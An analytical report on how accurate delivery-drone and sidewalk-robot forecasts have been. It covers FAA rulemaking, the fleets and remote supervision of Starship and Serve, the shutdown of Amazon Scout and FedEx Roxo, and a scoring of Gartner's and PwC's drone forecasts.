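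The test sites could have supplied some of the missing safety evidence. But GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015) reports that they received no federal funding, so the FAA could not tell them what to research. Companies also had little reason to use the sites, since they needed much the same approvals there as anywhere else. By March 2015, five of the six sites had made a total of a little over 195 flights. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Amazon's test flights, 195 flights without a failure would show only that fewer than about one flight in 65 fails. Companies needed more flights to collect the evidence that the FAA wanted before it allowed those flights.

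Detecting other aircraft is still difficult. Most of the waivers the FAA has granted rely on ADS-B, a system in which aircraft broadcast their GPS position by radio. The drone or a receiver on the ground picks up the signal, and the operator or the drone's software steers the drone away. Drone companies told GAO that this works from a few miles away. It fails when the other aircraft is not broadcasting, and gliders, crop dusters and some helicopters are exempt from the requirement to broadcast. These aircraft may also fly low, where delivery drones operate.

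Other sensors can fill part of the gap, but each has weaknesses. People GAO interviewed said cameras struggle to tell aircraft from birds, microphones pick up wind and traffic, and ground radar has a short range and is hard to move. Extra equipment also makes the drone heavier, which makes a collision more dangerous.

The FAA's proposed answer is partly a change to right-of-way rules. A drone flying under Part 108 would yield to aircraft that broadcast their position, but aircraft that do not would, in many places, have to yield to the drone. The FAA proposed exceptions around airports, in busy controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. For a glider pilot, this reverses a basic rule of the air, and the pilot may not see a small drone in time to give way. In 2026 the FAA reopened comments on two subjects, right of way and how to make crewed aircraft electronically visible.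 It wants a cheap portable device that would make them visible.

The FAA envisions a fuller solution in which all aircraft share their positions electronically, but according to its planning documents, it does not expect the first capabilities until about 2035. GAO found that the agency had not set out who would do what, or by when, to enable two-way communication between drones and other aircraft.

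### Did regulation cause the delay?

Drone companies have long argued that the rules held back a technology that was ready. In 2015 Mickey Osterreicher, a lawyer for news photographers who wanted to use drones, complained that the technology was growing exponentially while the law moved at a "glacial pace" (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2015). Ten years later, FLYING Magazine's *2 Rules Under Review Could Reshape U.S. Commercial Drone Operations* reported that the industry expected new rules to "open the floodgates" for drone delivery.

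The waivers partly support this argument. By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 for flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), so it had accepted many times that particular operators could fly this way safely. Furchtgott-Roth, in a comment on Part 108 published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that the proposal merely formalises flights that already take place. If so, the case-by-case process was mostly a burden. But the existing flights also weaken the claim that operators could not fly without the rule.

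The opposing view is that the FAA was waiting for evidence that the industry had not produced. The 2014 audit supports this view for the early years, when detection technology was immature, and Amazon's crashes in 2021 support it for later years. Neither view has to be right about the whole period, since paperwork may have delayed a small operator with a reliable light drone by years but made no difference to Amazon.

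Places where operators had permission earlier offer a better test. GAO found that Canada had had drone regulations since 1996 and Australia since 2002, and that approval for a test flight could take as little as ten days in Iceland, compared with more than 90 in the United States. But GAO also compared the rules in Australia, Canada, France and Britain with the FAA's 2015 draft and found the restrictions generally similar, so an early drone law did not necessarily allow a drone to fly out of the operator's sight.

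Rwanda allowed drone delivery, and Zipline, a US company, began flying blood to hospitals there in October 2016. It didn't start delivering for Walmart in Arkansas until November 2021. This five-year gap is probably the best argument for blaming US rules, although Rwanda also had less air traffic and a government customer with an urgent need. Hospitals will pay far more for fast delivery of blood than households will for shampoo.

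Wing's history suggests a much shorter delay. It opened a commercial service in Canberra, Australia, in April 2019 and one in Christiansburg, Virginia, that October, so Australia, the more permissive country, was only six months ahead. Wing then had more freedom to expand in Australia, and by August 2021 it had made 100,000 deliveries worldwide, more than half of them in the Australian city of Logan. But in 2023 it closed its service in Canberra, where residents had complained about noise.

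In Ireland, the drone company Manna has delivered meals and groceries since 2020 and had made about 200,000 deliveries by 2025. If we cautiously assume that each of Ireland's 5.4 million residents receives one parcel a month, 1 percent of the country's parcels would be about 650,000 a year. Manna's total over five years is less than a third of that. On the same assumption, 1 percent of Australia's parcels would be more than 3 million a year, about 30 times the number of deliveries Wing had made in all countries by August 2021.

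US drone deliveries grew quickly after the FAA relaxed its limits for individual companies. In late 2023 it allowed Wing and Zipline to fly beyond visual line of sight without ground observers, and it gave Amazon permission in May 2024. Walmart, which uses both Wing and Zipline, took more than four years to make its first million drone deliveries but only about three months to approach its second, which implies roughly 10,000 a day in the summer of 2026. This growth is good evidence that the earlier restrictions held down volume and that operators could grow fast without Part 108.

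Even with this growth, most of the shortfall remains. More than two years after Amazon received BVLOS permission, its drones make only about 2 percent of the deliveries needed for a material share of its US packages. Drones in China are even further from a material share.

Sidewalk robots do not need the FAA's permission. Virginia legalised them in early 2017 and many states followed, though some cities kept their own limits. Nine years later, sidewalk robots, like drones, had not won a material share of US meal deliveries, which shows that legal access to the customer's street is not enough to win one. Their problems differ from a drone's, so their record is not evidence of how drones would have done under looser rules.

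US regulation explains between six months and five years of the delay in starting a service, depending on the operator, and much of the slow expansion after that. It explains much less of the shortfall in share. The industry could reply that Rwanda and Ireland are small markets, and that a company may need the prospect of a large one before it invests in cheaper drones and automated sites. These comparisons cannot rule that out. Ellman, an industry representative, told Congress that the current rules deter investment in farm drones, and the same could be true of delivery. If it is, US drone deliveries should grow faster in the years after the final rule than they did under waivers.

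### Regulation as a fixed delay

Many delivery forecasts assumed that regulatory approval would take a short, known time once the machine was ready. McKinsey's 2016 report made a version of this assumption for road vehicles, expecting carmakers to get the rules changed in time. For drones, the length of the wait depended on the machine, because the FAA needed evidence about detection, radio links and crashes. An unsolved engineering problem therefore delayed the product and then the rule. A forecaster who estimates the engineering time and then adds a year for approval misses the second delay.

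Past delays give a better estimate than the deadline, but not a precise one. By May 2024, the FAA had eventually met two of the deadlines set in 2012, one 16 months late and the other 22. A forecaster who added those delays to the new deadline would have expected the Part 108 proposal between January and July 2026. It came out in August 2025, five to eleven months earlier than that forecast and eleven months after the deadline.

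The step from a proposal to a final rule has been easier to predict. The FAA took 16 months to finalise the small-drone rule, from February 2015 to June 2016, the same time Congress allowed for Part 108. Publishing the Part 108 rule will not immediately change what operators can do, because manufacturers will have to show that their drones meet standards the FAA has accepted, and operators will have to apply for permits or certificates. The FAA is also still learning how to handle more drones. *How New FAA Program Plans to Tackle Increased Drone Integration* (Daleo, 2026) reported that in August 2026 the agency announced a second phase of BEYOND, its programme for testing drone operations with state, local and tribal governments. The first phase lasted five years and revealed further problems to solve. Industry officials who spent years asking for the rule now describe it as a starting point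 for commercial scale, according to Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* (2026).

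## Sidewalk robots and their need for human help

Sidewalk robots had an easier start than drones because they need no permission from the FAA and can usually stop when something goes wrong. Ahti Heinla and Janus Friis, two co-founders of Skype, unveiled their company Starship in November 2015. Starship Technologies' *Skype co-founders launch a company with a mission to make local delivery* (2015) forecast that robots would deliver for 10 to 15 times less than existing services, making local delivery "almost free". The company also said the robots drove themselves 99 percent of the time, with human operators overseeing them.

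### Starship's forecasts

Two press reports gave figures for "almost free" delivery. *Skype founders are working on a robot that delivers groceries for $1.50* (Addady, 2015) reported that a customer would pay $1.50 per trip. The next summer, *Delivery Robots Are Coming to These Four Cities in July* (Addady, 2016) reported that Starship wanted to cut the cost of a London delivery from as much as £12 to £1, and expected one employee eventually to operate 100 robots at a time.

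Starship has not met the cost forecasts, but they had no date, so the delay cannot be measured. In April 2026, Starship Technologies (2026) gave a long-term target of about $1 per delivery, close to the figure from ten years earlier. The company says its robots already cost $3 to $4 less per delivery than a courier. That saving would be a tenfold cut only if a courier cost about $3.30 to $4.40 per delivery.

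In April 2018, Starship Technologies (2018) announced a plan to deploy more than 1,000 robots by the end of the year. Heinla told The Robot Report that the service would reach "hundreds of campuses" in the same period, counting both companies and universities. The service missed that campus target, and the company's own timeline lists 74 service areas of every kind for 2023 and 100 for 2024.

Starship probably missed the target of 1,000 robots too. It made about 2.5 million deliveries in 2025, or a little over two per robot per day for a fleet of 3,000. At that rate, 1,000 robots would make 100,000 deliveries in about six weeks. Starship did not reach 100,000 total deliveries until August 2019, more than seven months after the deadline.

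That month Starship Technologies (2019) set a new target of serving 100 university campuses within 24 months. According to the investor research site Sacra, the company raised money in February 2024 to expand from 50 campuses to more than 100, so two and a half years after the deadline it had reached about half its target. In June 2026 Starship Technologies (2026) announced that it would leave US campuses altogether and move more than 1,200 robots to grocery delivery.

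Despite the missed targets, Starship has grown large, with more than 3,000 robots in eight countries and over 10 million completed deliveries. Its yearly deliveries nearly doubled between 2024 and 2025. The company says its robots now make about one in five grocery deliveries in Finland. If so, their share there is far above the 1 percent threshold for a material share, although only for groceries and in one small country. Starship expects its grocery business to grow tenfold by mid-2028.

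In their 2016 McKinsey report, Joerss and colleagues were more careful about sidewalk robots than about drones and vans. They expected bicycle couriers to remain the best way to deliver within two hours in cities unless the robots became two to three times cheaper to run or could travel at 30 km/h instead of 5. This forecast has held up well, since sidewalk robots have become faster but have not reached 30 km/h.

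### Serve's fleet and revenue

Serve Robotics, which Uber spun off in 2021, met its main fleet target of deploying 2,000 robots by the end of 2025. Zacks' *Can SERV's Rapid Fleet Expansion Drive a Step-Change in Revenue Growth?* reports that the fleet passed 1,000 robots in the third quarter of that year and then 2,000. *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million* (Kataria, 2026) puts it at about 2,050 at the end of March 2026.

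Serve Robotics (2026) reported an average of 792 robots making deliveries each day in the second quarter of 2026, less than 40 percent of the fleet. Even this figure includes indoor robots from Diligent Robotics, a hospital robot maker that Serve bought in 2026.

Serve's revenue forecast was much less accurate than its fleet target. In November 2025 Serve Robotics (2025) projected that revenue would grow tenfold in 2026. Kataria reported in July 2026 that analysts expected $26 million for the year, the same as the company's own guidance and up from $2.7 million. Five weeks later Serve cut its guidance to between $9 million and $10 million.

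According to Axios' *Serve Robotics plots new strategy after breakup with Uber Eats* (2026), Serve chief executive Ali Kashani told investors that deliveries through Uber had fallen for the first time since 2022. He said Serve did not intend to renew its agreement with Uber because the companies disagreed about how to deploy the robots. Uber then disclosed that it had sold its whole stake in Serve. Advertising on the robots now brings in nearly half of Serve's food delivery revenue.

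Sanders (2026), in *Serve Robotics (NASDAQ:SERV) Issues Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Expectations By $0.02 EPS*, reports third-quarter revenue of $2.83 million, which brings the total for the first nine months to about $9.1 million. If the fourth quarter is similar, revenue for the year will be around $12 million, or 4.4 times the 2025 figure. That would beat the reduced guidance but be less than half of what Serve and the analysts expected in July. The hospital robots account for some of this revenue.

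| Forecast or target | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Starship, 2018: over 1,000 robots | End of 2018 | Probably missed. More than 3,000 by April 2026 |
| Starship, 2018: "hundreds of campuses" | End of 2018 | Missed. 74 service areas of all kinds in 2023 |
| Starship, 2019: 100 university campuses | August 2021 | Missed. About 50 in early 2024 |
| Serve: 2,000 robots | End of 2025 | Met, but fewer than 800 active per day in mid-2026 |
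| Serve, 2025: tenfold revenue growth | End of 2026 | Heading for about 4.4 times |

Serve controlled how many robots it built and put in cities, so it could meet the fleet target itself. To meet the revenue forecast, Serve also needed restaurants, delivery apps and customers to use the robots.

### Why Amazon and FedEx stopped

Amazon and FedEx each introduced a sidewalk robot in 2019 and gave it up in the same week of October 2022. The companies made few public forecasts that can be scored. FedEx's web page about its robot, Roxo, included questions about how many it would build and when customers could use them, but FedEx gave no number or launch date. It said only that the robot was still a prototype and that its most advanced tests yet would come in 2021.

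Amazon's robot, Scout, was about the size of a small cooler and was meant to save couriers' time. Supermarket News' *Amazon shelves pilot of robotic delivery vehicle* (2022) reports that the test began with six robots in one neighbourhood north of Seattle and later expanded to California, Tennessee and Georgia. According to Bloomberg's *Amazon Abandons Autonomous Home-Delivery Robot in Latest Cut* (2022), about 400 people worked on the project, and human minders walked with the robots during tests. Amazon was therefore still paying people to accompany the robots more than three years after the launch.

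An Amazon spokesperson said customer feedback had shown that parts of the programme "weren't meeting customers' needs", but did not say which parts. The handover may well have been one of them. Scout stopped at the front door and opened its lid, so somebody had to be at home to take the parcel, whereas a courier can leave it on the step or with a neighbour. Dobush (2019) had raised this problem at the launch.

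FedEx gave a financial reason for ending Roxo. In *FedEx Shuts Down Roxo Same Day Delivery Service*, Contreras (2022) quotes an internal memo in which an executive wrote that the robot "did not meet necessary near-term value requirements" for a company-wide reorganisation. FedEx and Amazon were both cutting costs at the time, and Amazon also ended a video-calling device and a telehealth service. The closures of Roxo and Scout are therefore weaker evidence against the technology than they first appear. But Amazon kept its drone programme through the same cuts and opened its first US drone services two months later, so its managers must have thought Scout had worse prospects than the drones.

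Starship also had a hard year and dismissed 11 percent of its staff that June. It survived with a different kind of service, concentrating from 2018 on campuses, which its marketing head described to Tech Monitor as "robot playgrounds". A campus has slow traffic, short distances and a single owner who can give permission for the whole site. At Starship's first corporate campus, run by the software company Intuit in California, the caterer rented ten robots by the month. The customers had just ordered food, so they were nearly always there to open the robot's lid.

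Serve also delivers mostly meals over short distances, though on city streets. Starship never worked only on campuses either, and by 2018 it had commercial services in several cities, including Milton Keynes in England. Heinla now says that closed and controlled environments gave Starship the experience and data to operate in open cities. The cargo may have mattered as much as the place, because a customer waiting for a meal will be there to take it from the robot, wherever it delivers.

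### What goes wrong on a pavement

Roads have lanes, signs and rules about who goes first, but on a pavement, as Dobush points out, people, pets and objects share the same space. A single trip from a shop to a house can include many situations that a person handles without noticing.

To cross a side street, a sidewalk robot has to get down from one kerb and up another. Many kerbs have a ramp, but a parked car may block it, and the robot then has to climb the kerb or find another route. FedEx built Roxo on the base of a wheelchair that can climb kerbs and steps. Roxo weighed about 450 pounds (204 kg) and carried 100 pounds (45 kg), which is a lot of weight to drive among pedestrians.

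Crossing the street is more dangerous than travelling along the sidewalk. The robot's cameras sit low, so parked cars can hide approaching traffic, and the software must estimate whether a driver has seen the robot and will stop. A car may hit the robot if it crosses too soon, but if it waits for too large a gap in traffic, it may never cross.

A wheelie bin or an electric scooter may leave a gap a few centimetres too narrow for a sidewalk robot, which has no arms to move the obstacle as a courier would. Construction work is harder still, because it makes the robot's stored map wrong and the only way past may be on the road. Pedestrians can step into the road after checking the traffic, but a company may have good reasons for forbidding its robots to do so.

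Snow hides the edge of the pavement, covers cameras and makes wheels slip, and ploughs often leave a ridge where the robot has to cross. It also affects every robot in a city on the same day, so a company cannot treat the resulting problems as unrelated rare events.

People interfere too, sometimes out of curiosity and sometimes to steal the cargo. The Verge Today (2015) pointed out that a robot moving at walking pace is an easy target for thieves and for teenagers who want to kick it. Its only defence was a camera and a speaker. Heinla explained that an operator could shout through the speaker that the police were coming.

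### Why 99 percent is not enough

Starship's figures allow a rough estimate of how often such events matter. Van der Hoeven reports in *Starship Robots Perform 10 Million Autonomous Deliveries* that the robots have made about 200 million road crossings, or about 20 per delivery, including the return trip.

Suppose the software handles each crossing correctly with probability *p*, and that failures are independent of each other. The chance that a delivery with *n* crossings includes at least one failure is then:

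1 − *pⁿ*

With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 20, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, or nearly one delivery in five. Crossings are only one kind of event, so the table also shows trips with 50 and 100 events of all kinds. All the success rates are hypothetical.

| Events per delivery | 99% success per event | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% of deliveries with a failure | 2.0% | 0.2% |
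| 50 | 39% | 4.9% | 0.5% |
| 100 | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |

If a delivery involves 50 events and a company wants 99 out of 100 deliveries to need no human help, the robot's software can fail only about once in 5,000 events.

Real failures are not independent. If most of them happen on a few bad streets, the average number of failures stays the same, but they affect fewer deliveries than the formula predicts, and each affected delivery needs help several times. Starship's robots make more than 125,000 crossings a day, so a 1 percent failure rate would mean at least 1,250 failures a day from crossings alone, and a 0.01 percent rate would mean about a dozen.

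A failure in this sense is rarely an accident. Usually the robot stops, and somebody has to decide what it should do next.

### What remote workers do

Remote workers do at least three jobs, which take very different amounts of labour. Driving takes the most, because each robot needs a worker's full attention while it is being driven. Addady reported in 2016 that Starship's employees would steer the robots until the machines became more familiar with each area. Eight months earlier, the company had said its robots were autonomous 99 percent of the time.

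In the second job, a worker watches video from several robots and intervenes when one is about to make a mistake. In the third, the software stops the robot when it detects a problem and alerts a worker, who might confirm that a crossing is clear or draw a path around an obstacle. Nobody needs to watch that robot between alerts. FedEx's operators could also speak to people near Roxo, including the emergency services.

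The forecast of 100 robots per worker makes sense only for the third job. If a robot needs help for 1 percent of its operating time, one worker has time for at most 100 robots, so Starship's two early claims are consistent. But that worker would have no spare time, and some requests would overlap. If 100 robots each need help 1 percent of the time at random, two or more will need it at once 26 percent of the time. With 50 robots, this falls to 9 percent.

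### Supervision ratios since 2016

Companies have published little data since 2016 to test the developers' figure of 50 to 100 robots per supervisor. In 2018 SlashGear's *Starship Has Big Campus Plans For Its Robot Delivery Fleet* noted that Starship did not say how often its operators took control. Serve's results for mid-2026 give the number of active robots and the hours they were available, but not the number of people supervising them. If each Scout robot had its own minder, the ratio on the pavement was about one to one.

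Companies do publish related figures that are easy to mistake for a supervision ratio. AllMind's *Q3 2025 Serve Robotics Inc Earnings Call* records a delivery reliability of nearly 100 percent. Nearly every order arrived, but an order would count even if it needed ten interventions along the way. Zacks reports that Serve's intervention rates were declining, but they could still have been high.

Van der Hoeven writes that Starship's robots now operate at "Level 4" without active human supervision. On the car industry's scale, a Level 4 vehicle drives itself under set conditions and does not rely on a person to take over in an emergency. If the description is accurate, Starship's workers have gone from watching the robots to answering their requests for help, which would be a major improvement on 2016. How many requests the robots make and how many workers answer them remains unclear.

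Without these numbers, a demonstration can look more autonomous than it is. A video of a sidewalk robot crossing a street looks the same whether software or a remote worker is steering, and videos of humanoid robots have the same problem. Percentages can also mislead. On a 30-minute trip, "autonomous 99% of the time" leaves 18 seconds for human control. If a worker spends those 18 seconds getting the robot across the busiest road, the trip hasn't shown that the software can handle the hardest part, which it must do before the service can run without people.

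### The case for permanent remote help

Operators reply that they never needed to remove people completely. An adviser to Starship argued on Robohub that control centres can fix any problem the robots cannot handle, and that the robots can pause in the meantime. A drone with a failing motor, by contrast, cannot stop and wait for help. On this view, solving the last rare cases in software would be a waste of money when a person can solve them in a minute.

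Remote help adds little to the cost of a delivery if workers only answer requests. If a worker costs $30 an hour and each request takes one minute, a request costs $0.50. A trip with 100 events and 99 percent success per event needs one request on average, so even this rather poor software adds only $0.50 per delivery. If a worker must watch the robot for an entire 30-minute trip, the cost is $15 with one worker per robot, or $1.88 with one worker for eight robots.

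Whether a robot needs constant supervision depends on whether its software can tell when it needs help. Stopping in front of a hole costs $0.50, but if the robot sometimes fails to detect the hole and drives in, somebody has to keep watching, however rare such mistakes are. Stopping is also a poor solution in the middle of a road. An outsider therefore needs to know both a company's intervention rate and how often its robots should have asked for help but did not.

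Operators also argue that remote help becomes cheaper as fleets grow. This is partly because random peaks in demand tend to even out across more robots. If each robot needs help 1 percent of the time, a company with 100 robots needs three workers on duty to answer every request immediately 95 percent of the time, or one for every 33 robots. With 1,000 robots, it needs only about 15, or one for every 67. Each worker can therefore cover twice as many robots without any improvement in the software. However, snow and network failures can affect many robots at once, so the peaks they cause do not even out in this way. Adding remote workers also does not help when a robot tips over and somebody has to pick it up.

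According to Serve's accounts, its robots' available hours grew almost sixfold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the direct cost of running the service fell from about $22 to $13 per robot-hour. The hospital robots complicate the comparison, but the 40 percent fall is in line with the operators' predictions. Revenue also fell, from about $4.10 to $3.60 per robot-hour. At $30 an hour, one worker for every eight available robots would cost $3.75 per robot-hour, more than the robots earn from deliveries, software and advertising together. Serve therefore needs well over eight robots per worker and many more orders per robot.

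## Gartner and PwC forecasts of delivery drones

Starship and Serve made forecasts about their own robots, whereas the research firm Gartner and the consultancy PwC forecast worldwide use of drone delivery services run by other companies. Gartner's forecasts became much bolder between 2017 and 2020. PwC published a ten-year forecast in 2024, and its figures for 2025 and 2026 can already be compared with what operators report.

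### From "several years" to a million drones

In February 2017, two months after Amazon's first delivery in England, Gartner (2017) predicted that delivery drones "will not be a major factor for several years" and would make up less than 1 percent of the commercial drone market by 2020. Its analyst Gerald Van Hoy cited the time drones spend flying back after each delivery. Nobody had yet shown that the deliveries could pay for the drones, and Van Hoy expected businesses to use them first, mostly for internal deliveries. *Sorry, Drone Deliveries Aren’t Coming Soon* (Vanian, 2017) also reported that a UPS executive considered battery life a significant obstacle.

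By December 2019 the firm was more optimistic. Gartner (2019) forecast that manufacturers would ship 24,900 drones for "retail fulfillment" in 2020 and 122,000 in 2023. The 2020 figure was 4.7 percent of the enterprise drones it expected that year, almost five times the maximum share it had forecast in 2017. Gartner still called retail a longer-term opportunity because of regulation and the difficulty of managing many flights over populated areas. It expected the fastest growth after 2023.

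The boldest forecast came five months later. *Cities should prepare for an increase in delivery drones* (Wray, 2020) reported Gartner's new estimate that more than a million drones "could be carrying out retail deliveries" by 2026, up from 20,000 in 2020. The number would have to grow by 92 percent a year. Gartner's Pedro Pacheco told Wray that emergency approvals during the pandemic would help persuade regulators, and that drones cost at least 70 percent less to operate than delivery vans. The cost estimate assumed that companies were already using drones at some scale, which is partly circular because companies will buy many drones only if they are cheap to run.

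Extending the 2019 forecast also gives a fleet of roughly a million drones. Retail shipments in that forecast grow by 62 percent in the final year. At that rate, manufacturers would have shipped about 1.3 million drones between 2019 and the end of 2026, enough for a fleet of a million after losses and retirements. Gartner may have used another method, but it could have reached the new number without any new evidence about delivery.

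### Was the 20,000 baseline credible?

The 2019 press release does not define "fulfillment," which usually includes warehouse picking and packing as well as delivery. But Gartner discusses the same numbers under the heading of retail deliveries, so it apparently meant delivery drones.

The release also gives a ratio of one drone to 18,000 retail employees worldwide in 2020. Multiplying 18,000 by the 24,900 drones shipped that year gives about 450 million employees, a plausible size for the world's retail workforce. Gartner therefore seems to have treated a year's shipments as the number of drones in use. The baseline of 20,000 is close to 24,900 and may also come from shipments. A shipped drone may not be in use, since a retailer might buy ten for a trial and then store them.

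The baseline looks far too high compared with actual delivery numbers. Wing, one of the largest operators, did not reach 100,000 total deliveries until August 2021. Even if all the world's retail drones made 200,000 deliveries in 2020, which is a generous estimate, a fleet of 20,000 would have averaged only ten deliveries per drone that year. The FAA's 2024 forecast reprints a table from the market researcher Teal Group that puts the number of delivery drones in the United States at 500 in 2023.

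The forecast for 2023 fails the same test. PwC's *Drone Deliveries* (2024) estimates that drones made just over a million deliveries to consumers worldwide in 2023, which is probably an overestimate. Even so, if manufacturers had shipped the 279,000 retail drones that Gartner forecast for 2019 to 2023, each would have averaged fewer than four deliveries in 2023.

Gartner's 2017 forecast, by contrast, was right. Gartner later expected manufacturers to ship about 530,000 drones in 2020. One percent of that is about 5,300, and the world very probably had fewer delivery drones. The early growth in Zipline's flights to hospitals also fits Van Hoy's expectation that drones would serve organisations before households, although those flights were not internal deliveries.

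### How many deliveries drones make

Operators rarely publish yearly figures. They announce lifetime totals when they reach a round number, and some of the totals overlap.

| Company | Published count | What the drones carry |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline | 2.5 million in total by July 2026, one million of them in the previous year | Medical supplies, meals and shopping |
| Wing | "Well over one million" in total by June 2026 | Meals and shopping |
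| Walmart | Nearly 2 million in total by August 2026 | Shopping, flown by Wing, Zipline and others |
| Amazon | Hundreds of thousands between January and August 2026 | Parcels |
| Meituan | 220,000 in total by the end of 2023 | Mostly meals |
| Manna | About 200,000 in total by 2025 | Meals and groceries |
| DoorDash | Tens of thousands in total by August 2026 | Mostly meals |

The Wing figure comes from sUAS News, *Wing and Walmart name seven new markets for drone delivery service* (2026). The Walmart, Amazon and DoorDash figures come from Sataua, *Amazon, Uber, DoorDash, and Walmart are taking the delivery wars* (2026). Wing and Walmart both count the orders Wing flies for Walmart, so adding up the figures in the table would count many deliveries twice.

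Zipline's total also has to be split into consumer and medical deliveries, because Gartner and PwC were forecasting consumer deliveries. In July, Zipline (2026) reported that it was making a delivery every 20 seconds, or about 4,300 a day, and that roughly 70 percent of its flights were in the United States. It mostly delivers meals and shopping there, while most of its flights elsewhere carry blood, medicines and other supplies to hospitals and clinics. Its claim to be the largest drone delivery company was therefore based for years on medical flights.

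Zipline missed its own growth forecast, but probably by only months. An undated Zipline fact sheet lists 540,000 deliveries to date and a plan to reach about a million by the end of 2023. *Flying* magazine reports that Zipline completed its second million in January 2026, after less than two years, so it must have reached its first million after January 2024.

The following estimates cover consumer deliveries only and are rough.

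| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Zipline in the US | 0.3 million | 1.5 million |
| Wing | 0.3 million | 2 million |
| Amazon, Meituan, Manna, Flytrex and all others | 0.5 million | 2 million |
| Total | 1.1 million | 5.5 million |

Zipline had made a million deliveries around Dallas and Fort Worth by early November, according to Dina (2026), in *Zipline nearly triples its value to $21.5bn as Walmart adds 300 sites*. Zipline's figure for 2026 adds half a million for the rest of the year and for other cities. This implies very fast recent growth, because Zipline's worldwide total rose by only half a million between January and July. Its Texas drones must have averaged more than 5,000 deliveries a day between then and early November.

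Wing's figure for 2026 is estimated from Walmart's. Walmart's partners were making about 10,000 deliveries a day in the summer, and Zipline's US flights could account for at most about 3,000 of these in July. If Wing made the other 7,000 a day from June to December, and far fewer before that, its 2026 total would be just under 2 million. In the last row, Amazon accounts for about a million deliveries in 2026. The rest is an allowance for Meituan, Manna, smaller operators, and Flytrex, which flies meals to US suburbs.

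If the four million parcels a year that China Daily attributes to Chinese drones were all deliveries to consumers, the total would rise to about 5 million in 2025 and 9.5 million in 2026. But in January 2026 Zipline (2026) claimed that its two million lifetime deliveries exceeded those of all its competitors combined. Both statements can be true if the Chinese drones carry batches of parcels between depots and village stations, because those flights would not be deliveries to consumers and each would count as many parcels. The lower totals therefore seem closer to what Gartner and PwC were forecasting.

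### Scoring the forecast of a million drones

Gartner forecast the number of drones, so checking its forecast means estimating the fleet from the number of deliveries. The 5.5 million consumer deliveries in 2026 average about 15,000 a day. Allowing for growth during the year, operators may be making 30,000 a day by December. At ten deliveries per drone per day, that would take 3,000 drones. Spares and quiet sites would raise the total, but even if the average drone made only one delivery a day, the fleet would be 30,000.

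Gartner's realised share is therefore at most about 3 percent, and more likely well below 1 percent. Gartner's use of "could" does little to excuse an error this large. There may well be fewer working delivery drones at the end of 2026 than the 20,000 Gartner thought already existed in 2020.

Factory capacity leads to the same conclusion. Dina reports that Zipline's plant near San Francisco can build up to 20,000 aircraft a year, so it would need 50 years at full output to make a million. Wing announced in November 2026 that it would invest up to $125 million over two years in a factory in Fort Worth, Texas. According to the TMTPost article *谷歌系Wing投资1.25亿美元建无人机厂*, the factory could eventually make tens of thousands of drones a year. Manufacturers are only now building the capacity to produce a fleet of the size Gartner used as its starting point.

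### PwC's path to 808 million deliveries

In its 2024 report, PwC forecast the number of drone deliveries rather than the number of drones. It expected consumer deliveries worldwide to grow from 5 million in 2024 to 808 million in 2034, or about 66 percent a year, and the cost of a delivery to fall from between $6 and $25 to about $2.

| Year | PwC forecast | Estimated deliveries | Realised share |
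|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 8 million | 1.1 million | 14 percent |
| 2026 | 13 million | 5.5 million | 42 percent |

With all the Chinese parcels included, the realised shares would be 64 and 73 percent. PwC's forecast was too high on either count, but far closer than Gartner's.

Most of the error was already present in the 2024 figure. PwC's report gives two figures for deliveries that year, 5 million in the forecast and 2 million in a passage on the industry's history. Even 2 million looks high. The largest consumer operators the report names are Wing, with 350,000 lifetime deliveries by September 2023, and Meituan, with 220,000 by the end of that year. Together they had made fewer than 600,000 deliveries over several years, yet PwC estimated more than a million for the industry in 2023 alone.

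Company targets may have made the market look larger. PwC mentions that Manna aimed to pass one million deliveries by the end of 2024, but Manna had made only about a fifth of that number by 2025. PwC also stood to gain if the market looked promising, because it sells advice and site-selection software to companies considering drone delivery.

The forecast cost of $2 depends on operators keeping their drones busy. For deliveries within 20 kilometres, PwC calculates a cost of $1.90 in 2034 if operators use their full capacity, but $6 if they use only a quarter of it. Like Gartner's forecast, PwC's relied on high volumes and low costs producing each other. That can happen in practice, but neither is independent evidence for the other.

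Even with the fast growth that PwC forecasts, drones would deliver only a small share of the world's parcels in 2034. The 808 million deliveries would equal 0.4 percent of the parcels that China alone handled in 2025. PwC estimates that drones could in principle replace 389 billion deliveries in 2034, about 480 times the number it expects them to make.

### Why the starting figure matters so much

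A constant-growth forecast multiplies a starting figure by the same factor every year:

Deliveries after *n* years = starting figure × (1 + growth rate)ⁿ

Any error in the starting figure carries through to every later year. If the start is five times too high, so is the forecast for the tenth year. At the growth rate that PwC chose, different estimates for 2024 lead to very different totals:

| Deliveries in 2024 | 2026 | 2030 | 2034 |
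|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 14 million | 106 million | 808 million |
| 2 million | 6 million | 42 million | 323 million |
| 1 million | 3 million | 21 million | 162 million |

The top row differs slightly from PwC's path, which grows a little more slowly at first. A gap of 4 million deliveries in 2024 is too small for most retailers to notice, but it grows to almost 650 million by 2034. An analyst studying a mature industry, such as parcel delivery by van, can look up last year's volume and be wrong by a few percent. In a new industry, the analyst has to reconstruct that volume from overlapping totals and press releases, and can easily be wrong by a factor of two or five.

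An error in the growth rate builds up more slowly, but over ten years it can matter just as much. Five million deliveries growing at 50 percent a year would reach 288 million in 2034 instead of 808 million. The growth rate is also unreliable when the starting volume is small, because a few new sites can double an industry's volume.

Gartner's forecast for 2026 overstated both the existing fleet and its growth. If the world had 1,000 retail delivery drones in 2020 and has 5,000 at the end of 2026, Gartner's baseline was 20 times too high. Gartner expected the fleet to grow 50-fold, but in this example it grew fivefold, so the growth factor was ten times too high and the final figure 200 times too high. Correcting the baseline alone would have lowered the forecast to 50,000 drones, which is still ten times too high.

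Growth in a young industry is also rarely constant. In January 2026 Zipline reported that its US deliveries had grown by about 15 percent a week for seven months. At that rate, they would have multiplied by more than 30 by mid-July. Instead, Zipline's worldwide pace rose from one delivery every 30 seconds to one every 20, which means US deliveries roughly doubled if its flights abroad stayed level. That is excellent growth for a delivery company, and Zipline did not claim that the weekly rate would last. But an analyst who put the weekly rate into the formula would have overestimated US deliveries by a factor of about 16 within half a year.

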